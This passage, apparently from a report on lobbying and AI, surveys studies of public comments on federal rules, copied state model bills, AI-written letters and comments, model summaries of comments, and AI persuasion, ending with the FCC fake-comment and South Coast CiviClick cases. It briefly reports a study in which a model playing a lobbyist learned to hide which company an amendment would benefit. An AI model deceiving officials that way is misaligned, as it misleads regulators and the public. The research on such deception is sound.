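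The range of 11 to 26 percent is a share of pairs, and one provision can appear in many pairs, so it is not the share of rewritten provisions that contain a commenter's words. It is also not the share of all comments that succeed, because the sample left out comments on provisions that the agency kept unchanged or deleted. Across the whole sample, 13.8 percent of the pairs showed direct uptake, while in 35.4 percent the agency rejected the commenter's suggestion.

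An agency can also borrow a comment's wording while rejecting the change the commenter wanted. One commenter objected to a plan for restricted airspace, pointing out that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year and that a temporary restriction would suit it better. The Federal Aviation Administration kept the restricted area but limited its use to 36 days a year.

DOCKET's coverage is uneven. The FCC received 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments, and Spangher and colleagues have not yet run the matching on FCC or SEC comments. The small model that filters pairs also did poorly on test pairs from several agencies, including the Department of Energy, where it had few correct examples to learn from. The uptake figures show that comments matter, but they combine all kinds of commenter, so they can't show who has the most influence. The data run to 2026, but the dataset does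 not mark comments written with AI, so it cannot yet show whether those do better or worse.

### One obligation at a time

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) applies a similar approach to a smaller set of EPA rules and looks more closely at who commented. Fan and Yao chose 36 rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, favoring ones that attracted attention, and matched 70,075 comments to the separate obligations in each proposal, such as a deadline or an emissions threshold. Twenty-nine of the rulemakings yielded a total of 12,243 usable obligations.

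Comments addressed only 684 of these obligations, or 5.6 percent, but the EPA revised about half of all the obligations. At least 89 percent of the revised ones therefore had no matching comment. If this is right, most changes between proposal and final rule have causes other than comments, such as the agency's own second thoughts, White House review or the threat of a lawsuit.

This finding probably understates the role of firms. More than half of the EPA's comments consist only of an attached file, and many organizations file long technical submissions this way. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 1,634 such comments and left out most of the others. A ninety-page annex from a company like Tarn could be among the missing comments. Fan and Yao also don't know how many true matches their method missed.

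Among the obligations Fan and Yao could match, 69.0 percent of those addressed by at least five comments were revised, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. But controversial rulemakings both draw more comments and change more, so Fan and Yao also compared obligations within the same rulemaking. That estimate still pointed toward more revision for obligations with more comments, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that drew at least one opposing comment and 68.3 percent of those that drew at least one supporting comment, a gap that could be due to chance.

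Fan and Yao had human readers sort the revisions to obligations with at least five comments into editorial changes, which leave a company's duties the same, and substantive ones. Organizations made up most of the commenters on 87 percent of the obligations with editorial changes, but on only 57 percent of those with substantive changes. That seems to contradict the idea that organized interests win the changes that matter. But the comparison is weak evidence because it covers only 115 obligations, 15 of them with editorial changes, and the difference shrinks within individual rulemakings. Organizations' names are also hidden in the data, so Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title whether an organization had sent it. When they used a stricter method of guessing, organizations were the majority of commenters on only four obligations.

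Estimates of how much a rule changes between proposal and final version depend on the method. Andrew Leahey (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, found that about 32 percent of proposed obligations survive to the final rule. In DOCKET, the figure for provisions is 57 percent. In the EPA rules, the share of obligations classed as modified rises from 27.4 to 61.8 percent if a match has to be in the same numbered section, because the EPA often renumbers provisions it keeps. A claim that comments changed "most of a rule" could therefore result from how the text was matched.

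### What businesses put on the record

Tran and colleagues studied what commenters submitted to agencies in 40 AI dockets, but did not measure what the commenters got in return. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups and governments cited 2.1 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses, and those from trade associations cited 1.7 times as many. Businesses cited websites more often than any other type of source.

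Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Firms may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them, in which case their own comments understate what industry as a whole puts on the record. Citations are also an imperfect measure of evidence. A firm that reports its own unpublished factory tests gives the agency information that nobody else has, but a count of cited sources misses it.

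Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own organization. These 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. Tran and colleagues suggest that any risk of information capture may come from a few organizations that keep introducing their own evidence, rather than from industry in general. They could not test whether the evidence had any effect, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

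Spangher and colleagues think their data support the theory of information capture. In DOCKET, 63 percent of industry's claims are mainly about economic costs and benefits, and 67 percent of law firms' claims are mainly about legal authority, while individuals spread their claims over many subjects. These figures show only that industry and law firms concentrate on arguments that agencies must address. Neither study measured whether other groups then dropped out, or whether the rules changed as a result.

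### Why winning is hard to read

Studies of comments can understate or overstate industry's influence because agencies write their proposals knowing who will object. Suppose the Department of Energy wants a limit of 1.8 kilowatt-hours per dryer load but proposes 2.4 because it expects the manufacturers to sue. The manufacturers are satisfied and file no comments, and the final limit is 2.4. They had a large influence, but a study of comments would find none. Now suppose the Department wants 2.2, proposes 2.0 to leave room for a concession, and settles on 2.2 after the manufacturers protest. The same study would count this as a win for industry, although the Department got exactly what it wanted.

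Brian Libgober examined this problem formally in *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020), treating the proposal as a strategic choice and the comments as a response to it. Parties that like a proposal have less reason to comment, so a sample of comments overrepresents those who still want changes. Explicit opposition was 2.3 times as common as explicit support in the comments Fan and Yao analyzed, which fits this account.

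Much of the lobbying also takes place before a docket opens. Libgober's *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, another 2020 article, studies meetings alongside comments. The SEC results suggest why meetings matter, since firms' lead was largest on the first draft. The cause is uncertain, because firms may have persuaded the SEC in those meetings, or the SEC may have invited firms whose views it already shared. If early access matters most, AI that writes better comments will add little, because comments come too late in the process. AI that spots a coming rule months earlier and prepares a firm's case for the first meeting could help more.

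Finally, a party can win without capturing anyone, as Tarn does when it corrects the Department's price for heat pumps. Downing and colleagues say their findings do not prove capture, because an agency may side with one group for good reasons. None of these datasets contains a measure of the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires.

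## Text-matching studies of copied bills

Trade associations and advocacy groups have given US state legislators finished bills for decades. When a legislator introduces one of these model bills, software can match its wording to the original, much as it can match wording in a federal rule to a comment. Researchers and journalists have used such software to count copied bills and identify the legislators who rely on them. The results help show how much difference it makes to give legislators free drafting.

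### How software finds a copy

Suppose Tarn's trade association publishes a model bill containing the sentence "A city may not limit the electricity that a household dryer uses." The software cuts it into seven overlapping sequences of six words. The first runs from "A" to "the", the second from "city" to "electricity", and so on. One state's bill reads "A city or county may not limit the electricity that a household dryer uses." The two added words break the first two sequences, but the other five, or 71 percent, still match. If researchers set their threshold at 60 percent, the sentence counts as a copy.

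Another method, alignment, finds the best-matching stretch of text and tolerates small edits. It might give two points for each matching word and subtract one for each word inserted, dropped or changed. A perfect copy of the 12-word sentence would score 24, and the state's version would score 22.

Both methods also pick up boilerplate. Thousands of unrelated bills contain a sentence like "This act takes effect on January 1 following its passage." Researchers can ignore phrases that many bills share, or require more matching text than boilerplate alone could produce.

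Rewording is harder to deal with. A second state's bill might read "No municipality shall restrict how much power a clothes dryer in the home consumes." This would have nearly the same effect as the model, but the two share no six-word sequence, and their alignment score is 3. A lower threshold catches more partly reworded copies, but also more coincidental matches.

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, compared 1,804 state and federal bills about AI with three model bills. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of 80 percent or more in the bill. Reporters had already linked six state bills to a model reportedly promoted by Workday, a large human resources company. One of the six, from Connecticut, fell below the threshold. The software also found another bill, in Oklahoma, that the reporters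 had not listed.

### Ten thousand copies

In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of copied bills. The journalists collected nearly a million state bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018, and more than 2,100 model bills. Their software compared a bill with a model only if the two shared a keyword, such as "guns", and a six-word string. It then scored the pair out of 100, based on the longest string they shared and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words.

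The journalists counted only bills that scored 80 or higher. They found about 10,000 copied bills over eight years, about 2,100 of which became law, according to Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022). Copies made up roughly 1 percent of the bills introduced. The true share is probably higher, because many groups keep their model bills private and the journalists estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cutoff were also likely copies.

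Some of these bills served a single industry. In one case in the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*, a car dealers' association wrote a bill that would let dealers sell used cars under recall if they disclosed the recall somewhere in the sales documents. Legislators had introduced versions of it in 11 states, and two states had adopted it. But liberal and conservative advocacy groups also write model bills. Of the AI bills that Pham and colleagues examined, 12 closely matched a model bill from a civil rights organization and nine matched one from Workday.

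Bills can also share wording for reasons other than lobbying. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a study of state AI bills, found that legislators reintroduced bills from earlier sessions and filed duplicates within the same session, but it found only limited reuse of text from other states' earlier sessions. A legislator who reintroduces a copied bill every year adds to the count of copied bills each time.

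### Which legislators copy

The best-known source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. Its task forces of companies and state legislators draft the bills, and the corporate members can block drafts they dislike. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) uses a leaked internal list showing that states enacted 231 ALEC bills in 1995.

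Legislators with little time for policy work relied on ALEC more. Hertel-Fernandez combined the list with a survey of legislators to estimate how many ALEC bills a state would enact, depending on how much time its legislators spent on policy relative to campaigning and constituents' problems. The estimate was 14 bills if they spent the least time on policy and about two if they spent the most. States that spent less on legislative staff and other support also enacted more ALEC bills.

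The same pattern appeared among 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Committee leaders usually have more staff and expertise than other members. Legislators with no leadership roles took an estimated 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more. The gap was much wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35 percent compared with 10 percent, but there was no clear difference among the most liberal. This fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free labor for legislators who already agree with the lobbyists.

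These are correlations from a single year, and ALEC compiled the list itself, although Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all of its entries in the ten states to real legislation. LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* cites a contrary finding by another researcher, that legislators with more experience and resources are more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both findings could be true if well-staffed legislators introduce more bills of every kind, so that ALEC's make up a smaller share of a larger total.

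### Copied amendments in the European Parliament

In 2013 the European Parliament was working on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems noticed that dozens of amendments copied text word for word from papers by lobbyists for Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and European banks. According to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*, members often could not remember their own amendments.

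A website called LobbyPlag then let the public compare the texts side by side. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy laws* (2013) counted 19 members who had proposed copied amendments. The observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, blamed close ties with industry and a lack of time and in-house expertise. The British member Malcolm Harbour had proposed the most, 14. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation* reported that about 25 percent of his amendments had lobby content.

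Besides industry, the civil rights group European Digital Rights was a source of text. Out-Law News' *Albrecht's proposed health data research processing restrictions near-identical to EDRi lobby papers* documented that Jan Philipp Albrecht, the member leading the Parliament's work on the law, proposed amendments nearly identical to the group's. His definition of "profiling" differed from theirs by one word.

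Members submitted 3,998 amendments to the law in all. Moulonguet studied how the Parliament reached its position, found that the roles of Albrecht and the lead committee mattered more than most other factors, and described the outcome as oriented toward fundamental rights. The civil rights group may have gained more from one well-placed ally than the companies did from many copied amendments.

### Drafting was already cheap

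Organized groups had plenty of ready-made legal text long before language models. According to Hertel-Fernandez, companies paid ALEC between $7,000 and $25,000 a year and legislators paid $50. In return, legislators got draft bills, research and expert witnesses for hearings. In the early 1990s ALEC answered 100 to 200 research requests a month, often within hours. A language model could make this service cheaper, but companies already paid little compared with what a favorable law can be worth to them.

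Most bills copied from free model text also failed to become law. ALEC claimed that legislators introduced 826 of its bills in 2009 and that states enacted 115, about one in seven. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* found a similar proportion between 1995 and 2013, tracing 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones to the proposals of a leading business lobbying group. These figures don't show whether copied bills do better or worse than others. But a group that can already get hundreds of bills introduced in a year is short of committee time and votes, which AI drafting does not supply.

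Free drafting may matter more to legislators with little staff. In a survey reported by The Economist (2026), 44 percent of state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024. If legislators copy bills because they lack help, a part-time legislator with a language model may need ALEC less. But the model can't replace ALEC's conferences, where legislators and companies get to know each other.

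### Tailoring and disguise

Adapting a model bill to each state takes work, which the argument that drafting was already cheap leaves out. Critics quoted by Route Fifty say that legislators who borrow text can miss conflicts with their own state's laws. The sentence about dryers might contradict one state's building code and use a term that another state defines differently. Tarn's association could pay a lawyer in every state to check, or have an AI agent produce fifty versions and pay lawyers only to review them. The public would also benefit somewhat, since a bill that fits existing law causes fewer disputes. But cheaper tailoring would also make smaller provisions worth pursuing in the states, as cheaper lobbying might in Congress.

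AI can also hide where a bill came from. Legislators did this by hand long before AI. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and declare them his own. Using a language model to reword every sentence of a bill takes almost no effort.

Disguising a copied bill is useful only if exposure does some harm, and many legislators don't seem to fear exposure. Reporters on the 2019 investigation interviewed 44 who had sponsored or signed on to model bills, and most of those who spoke were open about their sources, according to the Center for Public Integrity. But the Workday model suggests that publicity can matter. Pham and colleagues found five closely matching bills in 2024, when the press reported on the model, and one in the first months of 2025. They think the coverage and opposition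 to the model may have contributed to the drop. However, a text-matching study would also find fewer copies if legislators had started to reword them.

### Searching for meaning instead of wording

Researchers have been developing methods to recognize reworded copies. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) describes a model trained on 4,721 pairs of legislative passages that people had sorted into five classes of similarity. More recently, in *Large Language Models for Text Reuse*, Rodilla applied language models to about 93,000 amendments in the Spanish Parliament. Older methods can't measure the success of an amendment that only names an article to delete, because the amendment contains none of the article's text.

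Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, looked for positions that members shared with lobby groups, even when the wording differed. They gave a language model the old and new versions of each article that a member wanted to amend, and asked it for a sentence that a lobby group favoring the change might say. They then scored how close the sentence was in meaning to summaries of real position papers, much as Spangher and colleagues matched comments to rules. They ran a similar comparison on members' speeches.

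This method can give high similarity scores to texts with opposite aims. A speech and a position paper that both supported a European pension product scored 0.916 out of 1. A speech supporting a data-sharing agreement with the United States and a paper opposing it scored 0.904. For the speeches, Suresh and colleagues therefore added a second model to discard pairs in which the texts contradicted each other.

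Suresh and colleagues tested the amendment method against re-elected members' later disclosures of meetings with lobby groups. When the method compared a member and group that had met with a pair that had no recorded meeting, it ranked the pair that had met higher about 77 percent of the time. This makes it useful for deciding where to look, but far too unreliable to support an accusation of copying. Suresh and colleagues stress that a match shows similar views, which may or may not result from influence. An exact copy is stronger evidence because two people rarely write the same long sentence independently. If rewording becomes routine, researchers will still be able to find bills that resemble a lobby group's proposal but will have more trouble proving where the text came from.

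### Measuring AI-written bills

Other researchers look for signs of AI in the writing. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before 2021 and AI-written versions of them. When they applied it to newer texts, they found a steady rise in undisclosed AI writing from 2022 onward. The Swedish texts were motions, in which members of parliament propose policy changes.

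In the US Congress, AI writing is common but seems to have had little effect on bills so far. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran every bill and the Congressional Record since 2023 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. AI had largely written 26 percent of the "extensions of remarks", written additions to the record that are often ceremonial, but only 3 percent of floor speeches. Decker found no ideological difference between substantive bills written by AI and other substantive bills, and members who used AI did not introduce more bills than their earlier output would predict. But Decker measured ideology on broad scales, such as economic and social policy, which could easily miss a clause written for one company. Detection also doesn't show whether a lobbyist or a member's own staff used the AI.

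The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, publishes proposed and final federal rules. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, used the same detector on 386 of its AI-related documents and found no sign of AI writing through April 2026. They caution that paraphrasing can defeat such detectors, so heavily edited AI drafts from an agency or firm might go undetected.

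## Experiments with language models writing letters and comments

Detectors can show that AI wrote a text, but they can't measure its effect. A letter to an official might pass as human-written, get a reply, change the official's view or change the law, and achieving one of these doesn't guarantee another. Researchers have tested whether people can spot AI-written comments, whether state legislators answer AI-written letters, and whether AI messages change ordinary citizens' views. The experiments so far don't show whether AI text changes officials' views or laws.

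### Passing as human

In 2019 Idaho asked the federal government for permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), Max Weiss took 18,896 comments about similar requests from other states, replaced those states' names with Idaho's, and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the edited comments. The model produced about 179,000 new comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them, kept the 1,001 most coherent and wrote a program that filed them over four days. They made up 55 percent of the comments the government received on Idaho's request.

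Some of the comments described invented experiences, including one written as if by a social worker with 35 years in the job. Weiss then paid people online to judge 20 comments each, drawn from a pool that was half human and half AI. He counted only the 108 judges who had first passed a test with some obviously artificial comments. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

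Weiss had thrown out about half of the AI comments he read, so the judges never saw the model's typical output. They also weren't officials, who read many comments on one subject and might notice a pattern. The experiment is now outdated as a test of the technology, because current models write far more coherently than GPT-2 and don't need a person to discard half of their work.

### Getting a reply

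*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (Brookings, 2023) describes a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on state legislators. Student assistants wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote new letters modeled on them. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators.

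Legislators replied to the AI letters only about two percentage points less often than to the human-written ones. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education the AI letters got slightly more replies, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes their reply rate was about four points lower. GPT-3's letters sometimes contained errors that suggested a machine had written them, such as one that introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father.

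A reply is weak evidence of influence, because an office can send every apparent voter a standard paragraph and do nothing more. The legislators in 2020 also had little reason to suspect that software had written to them. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to trust letters less as AI spreads and to rely more on polls and town meetings. If so, a household with a real complaint would lose more than Tarn, whose lobbyist can get a meeting.

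### Knowing what to ask for

Tarn needs to find the bills that affect it and ask for the right changes. It doesn't need to pass as an ordinary citizen, because it signs its own letters. Nay tested both finding bills and asking for changes in the 2023 trial of AI lobbying. He gave an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, the title and summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its own business, and had it judge whether the bill might matter to the company.

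The model was right in 75.1 percent of 485 cases. Because most bills don't matter to most companies, answering "no" every time would have been right in 70.9 percent, or about 20 fewer cases, but would be useless to a lobbyist. The previous model, text-davinci-002, was right in only 52.2 percent. It made about 232 mistakes when only 141 bills were relevant, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 90 irrelevant ones.

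The 23-point gain from one model to the next mattered more than the score, and Nay took it as a sign that models would keep improving at such work. Both models are long obsolete, so the 75 percent score doesn't measure what an AI lobbyist could do in late 2026.

The model needed more help with the letters. Its first draft for the drug company Alkermes, about a bill letting Medicare negotiate drug prices, warmly supported the negotiations, even though they could easily cost the company money. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and less regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its requests. The next draft asked the government to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when negotiating. Nay didn't send the letters, so the trial shows only that a model could write them.

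Later researchers gave models several rounds. In *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024), a model playing a lobbyist became better at hiding which company an amendment would benefit after a second model, playing a critic, gave it feedback. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), models play the parties affected by a bill. Each can send the others a one-sentence argument, and each then decides again whether the bill would help or harm it. Both studies test models against other models, and a legislator who has known a lobbyist for ten years may react differently.

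### Better comments without better understanding

Citizens who want to comment on a rule often struggle with the proposal itself. For *Whose voice counts?* (2026), Arsenault and Kreps asked people to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without. At every level of education, people who had the model's help reported that writing was easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher.

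The model's help raised the quality of comments but did not improve how well people felt they understood the policy. Arsenault and Kreps found that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. No educational group gained more from the help than the others, so the gap between groups did not close.

Equal gains could still matter if agencies ignore comments below some standard. For example, if an agency considered only comments that scored at least five out of ten, two extra points would get a comment that scored four considered, while one that already scored seven would be considered anyway. Whether agencies work this way is uncertain, because the experiment used mock comments and measured reviewers' ratings rather than an agency's response.

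If a model helps someone write a better comment on a proposal, but the writer understands the proposal no better than before, the model may have supplied some of the substance, and the argument may not be entirely the writer's own.

### What models say about a proposed rule

Spangher and colleagues tested the substance of comments written by language models. They built a benchmark, DOCKETBench, from 558 rulemakings in their DOCKET dataset. Each model reads a proposed rule and comments on how it should change. Other models then split the comment into separate claims and compare them with the 43,371 claims that real commenters made about the same proposals.

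Between 18 and 30 percent of the models' claims matched something a real commenter had said. Spangher and colleagues also measured which commenters the models' claims agreed with. For example, a model's claim and a union's claim about the same safety deadline agree if both support an earlier date, and disagree if the model's claim supports a later one. The last two columns give the percentage of such pairs that agreed.

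| Model | Claims that a real commenter also made | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | Government bodies (68%) | Labor unions (38%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | Government bodies (65%) | Labor unions (48%) |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | Industry (68%) | Labor unions (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | Government bodies (47%) | Labor unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organizations (40%) |

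A claim can be good even if no commenter made it, and the benchmark doesn't judge whether claims are correct. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with any other group, though the tendency was stronger in the models. But the models' claims differ from people's in more than the match rate. Only 5 percent of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal, compared with 30 percent of human claims. Sixty percent of its claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent of human claims, and almost none drew on experience. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with only 6 percent of the models' claims.

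Telling a model to write as a particular group did little to fix this, since it changed the model's position much more than the points it raised. Giving GPT-5 facts drawn from comments on other rulemakings worked better, raising its match rate from 18.1 to 24.7 percent. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information more than instructions. That should favor Tarn, which can give a model its own cost data and test results, over a household that can give the same model only its electricity bill.

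All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and the researchers ran it on a low reasoning setting. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic and Google also have much stronger models than any in the test. Among the three OpenAI models tested, the more capable ones did not match real claims more often, though they came closer to the style of real comments. GPT-5 also treated the groups more evenly than the two smaller models did. Newer models could therefore sound even more like the public without raising more of the public's concerns.

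### When a model reads the comments

According to *When "Government-Approved" LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, at least ten US agencies also use language models to analyze the comments they receive. An official may then see a summary instead of the comment, so a comment's influence depends partly on how a model processes it.

In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others to LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Janssen and colleagues removed all signs of who had written 182 real comments on two environmental rules. They then added a name and an occupation, either financial analyst or street vendor, and had eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Flash, summarize every version. The models produced more than 106,000 summaries.

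When the same comment was attributed to a "street vendor", the models' summaries kept slightly less of its meaning and used simpler language. The effect was small, about 1 percent in similarity to the original and 0.7 of a school grade in reading level, but it appeared with every name and in all eight models. The writer's gender made no difference, and the effects of race were inconsistent. The occupation effect seemed larger for poorly argued comments, while added spelling and grammar mistakes hardly mattered. Help with the argument might therefore protect a street vendor's comment more than help with the spelling.

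Kim and colleagues used a one-line instruction and ordinary commercial models, so agencies' own systems may behave differently. They also removed organizations' names, so their results don't show whether a model would summarize a comment from Tarn more faithfully than one from a consumer group.

Canadian officials used several language models, with human review, to process responses from 11,383 people to a consultation on a national AI strategy. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (2026), Mahajan compared about 5,250 responses on two topics with the six-sentence official summary of each. Software scored how close each response was in meaning to the nearest sentence of the summary.

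Mahajan counts 15 to 17 percent of respondents as effectively excluded, meaning that their scores are more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16 percent of people are that far below, so the differences between groups are more informative than the overall figure. In the discussion of trust, 88 percent of a group that distrusted technology and its oversight were excluded, compared with none of a group that wanted to build public trust in AI. Not all critics fared badly, since fewer than 1 percent of one group skeptical of AI in education were excluded.

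By the same measure, six randomly chosen responses represented the public better than the official summary on both topics. Some of that gap may reflect style, because citizens' answers tend to sound more like each other than like a government document. The comparison also can't separate the models' choices from those of the officials who reviewed their work. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* likewise warns that models can underrepresent minority views, and that the order in which they receive contributions can bias their summaries.

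These findings suggest that AI may help agencies cope with longer dockets less than hoped. Summaries reduce how much staff have to read, but if they omit unusual objections, they most benefit commenters whose arguments the agency already knew.

### Changing a view

Experiments on persuasion have mostly used members of the public. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes three experiments from late 2022 that used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, both now obsolete. The 4,829 American participants gave their opinion of a policy, read a short message and gave their opinion again. The policies tested ranged from a public smoking ban to an assault weapons ban, and the AI messages were able to persuade people.

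Researchers have tested more recent models against stronger competition. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le found that seven models from four developers were more persuasive overall than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled people, including four world champion debaters, and found AI more persuasive.

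*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages about four policies, including drug imports and the legal liability of social media platforms. Researchers told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive. Requiring firms to label AI-written letters might tell officials who is writing to them, but this result suggests that it wouldn't make the letters less persuasive.

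In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behavior.

Legislators and regulators are much harder to persuade. They hear from both sides, have advisers, and answer to voters or courts for their decisions. A citizen reading about drug imports may be forming an opinion for the first time, while an official who has worked on appliance rules for years probably isn't. And if Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, persuasiveness isn't what a lobbyist most needs from a model. AI may help Tarn more by mobilizing the public, since a company that can get many more people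 to sign a petition can show officials real signatures.

### Changing a law

Testing whether AI text changes law is difficult even in principle, because an experiment that let AI-written comments count would interfere with a real decision. Weiss asked the government to withdraw his comments once the comment period closed, so that they could not affect who got health insurance in Idaho.

Small effects are also hard to detect. In the earlier example of a tax credit, lobbying raised the chance of passing only from 5.0 to 5.1 percent. Researchers would need about 750,000 provisions with the extra lobbying and as many without it to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Even the search for copied state bills covered fewer than a million bills.

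Rulemaking offers better prospects for experiments because a single docket contains many separate requests. Researchers could offer AI drafting help to a random half of the community groups that want to comment, and compare how often agencies adopt each half's requests. If the help raised the success rate from 10 to 15 percent, about 700 requests in each half could be enough to detect the difference, though more would be needed if requests in the same docket tend to succeed or fail together. Real groups would be asking for things they want, so nobody would have to deceive an agency.

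## Case reports and counts of AI use in comment campaigns

Outside experiments, the evidence on AI in comment campaigns comes from reporters who have traced individual campaigns and researchers who have run AI detectors over large collections of text. Reporters have found people whose names appeared on emails they never wrote. But a forged comment isn't necessarily written by AI, since the largest known case of fake comments is older than ChatGPT.

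### Eighteen million fakes before ChatGPT

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The docket drew more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

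An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on outside firms, whose campaign to repeal net neutrality produced 8.5 million fake comments, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). That comes to about 50 cents a comment. The firms were lead generators, which normally collect consumers' contact details for marketers. Six of them signed real people's names without asking, according to passages of the attorney general's report quoted in Hot Air's *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality* (2021). One copied people's details from a data breach. A 19-year-old computer science student in California submitted more than 7.7 million fabricated comments in favor of net neutrality.

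Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and Law&Crime quotes the report's conclusion that the office had not found them in violation of New York law. A law-following AI agent given the same job would have refused to sign people's names without their agreement, which the human contractors were willing to do.

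The fakes probably did not change the FCC's decision. *AG Report* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) notes that the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, supported repeal. Both sides had millions of fake comments. The FCC also had no duty to count comments as votes, so it could have repealed the rules without relying on any of the fakes.

Schneier on Security (2021) noted that investigators caught this scheme because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce comments that seem genuine. But the text was probably never the expensive part, since a form letter costs almost nothing to copy and the lead generators were selling names. AI can make a large number of comments look less alike, but it can't get that many people to agree to sign them.

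### The South Coast emails

A more recent case resembles the invented fight over dryers. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After almost two years of work, its staff proposed fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters. The rules would also have set manufacturers targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30 percent of heater sales in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036. The staff expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. In June 2025 the district's board rejected them 7–5 and sent them back to a committee.

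Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Its agenda items usually draw only a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, in an investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. Klink did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

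Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described their methods in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its own database, or about 25 for every email the district received. The district amended the rules midway through the campaign, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick ran a second round, which produced three times as many emails as the first.

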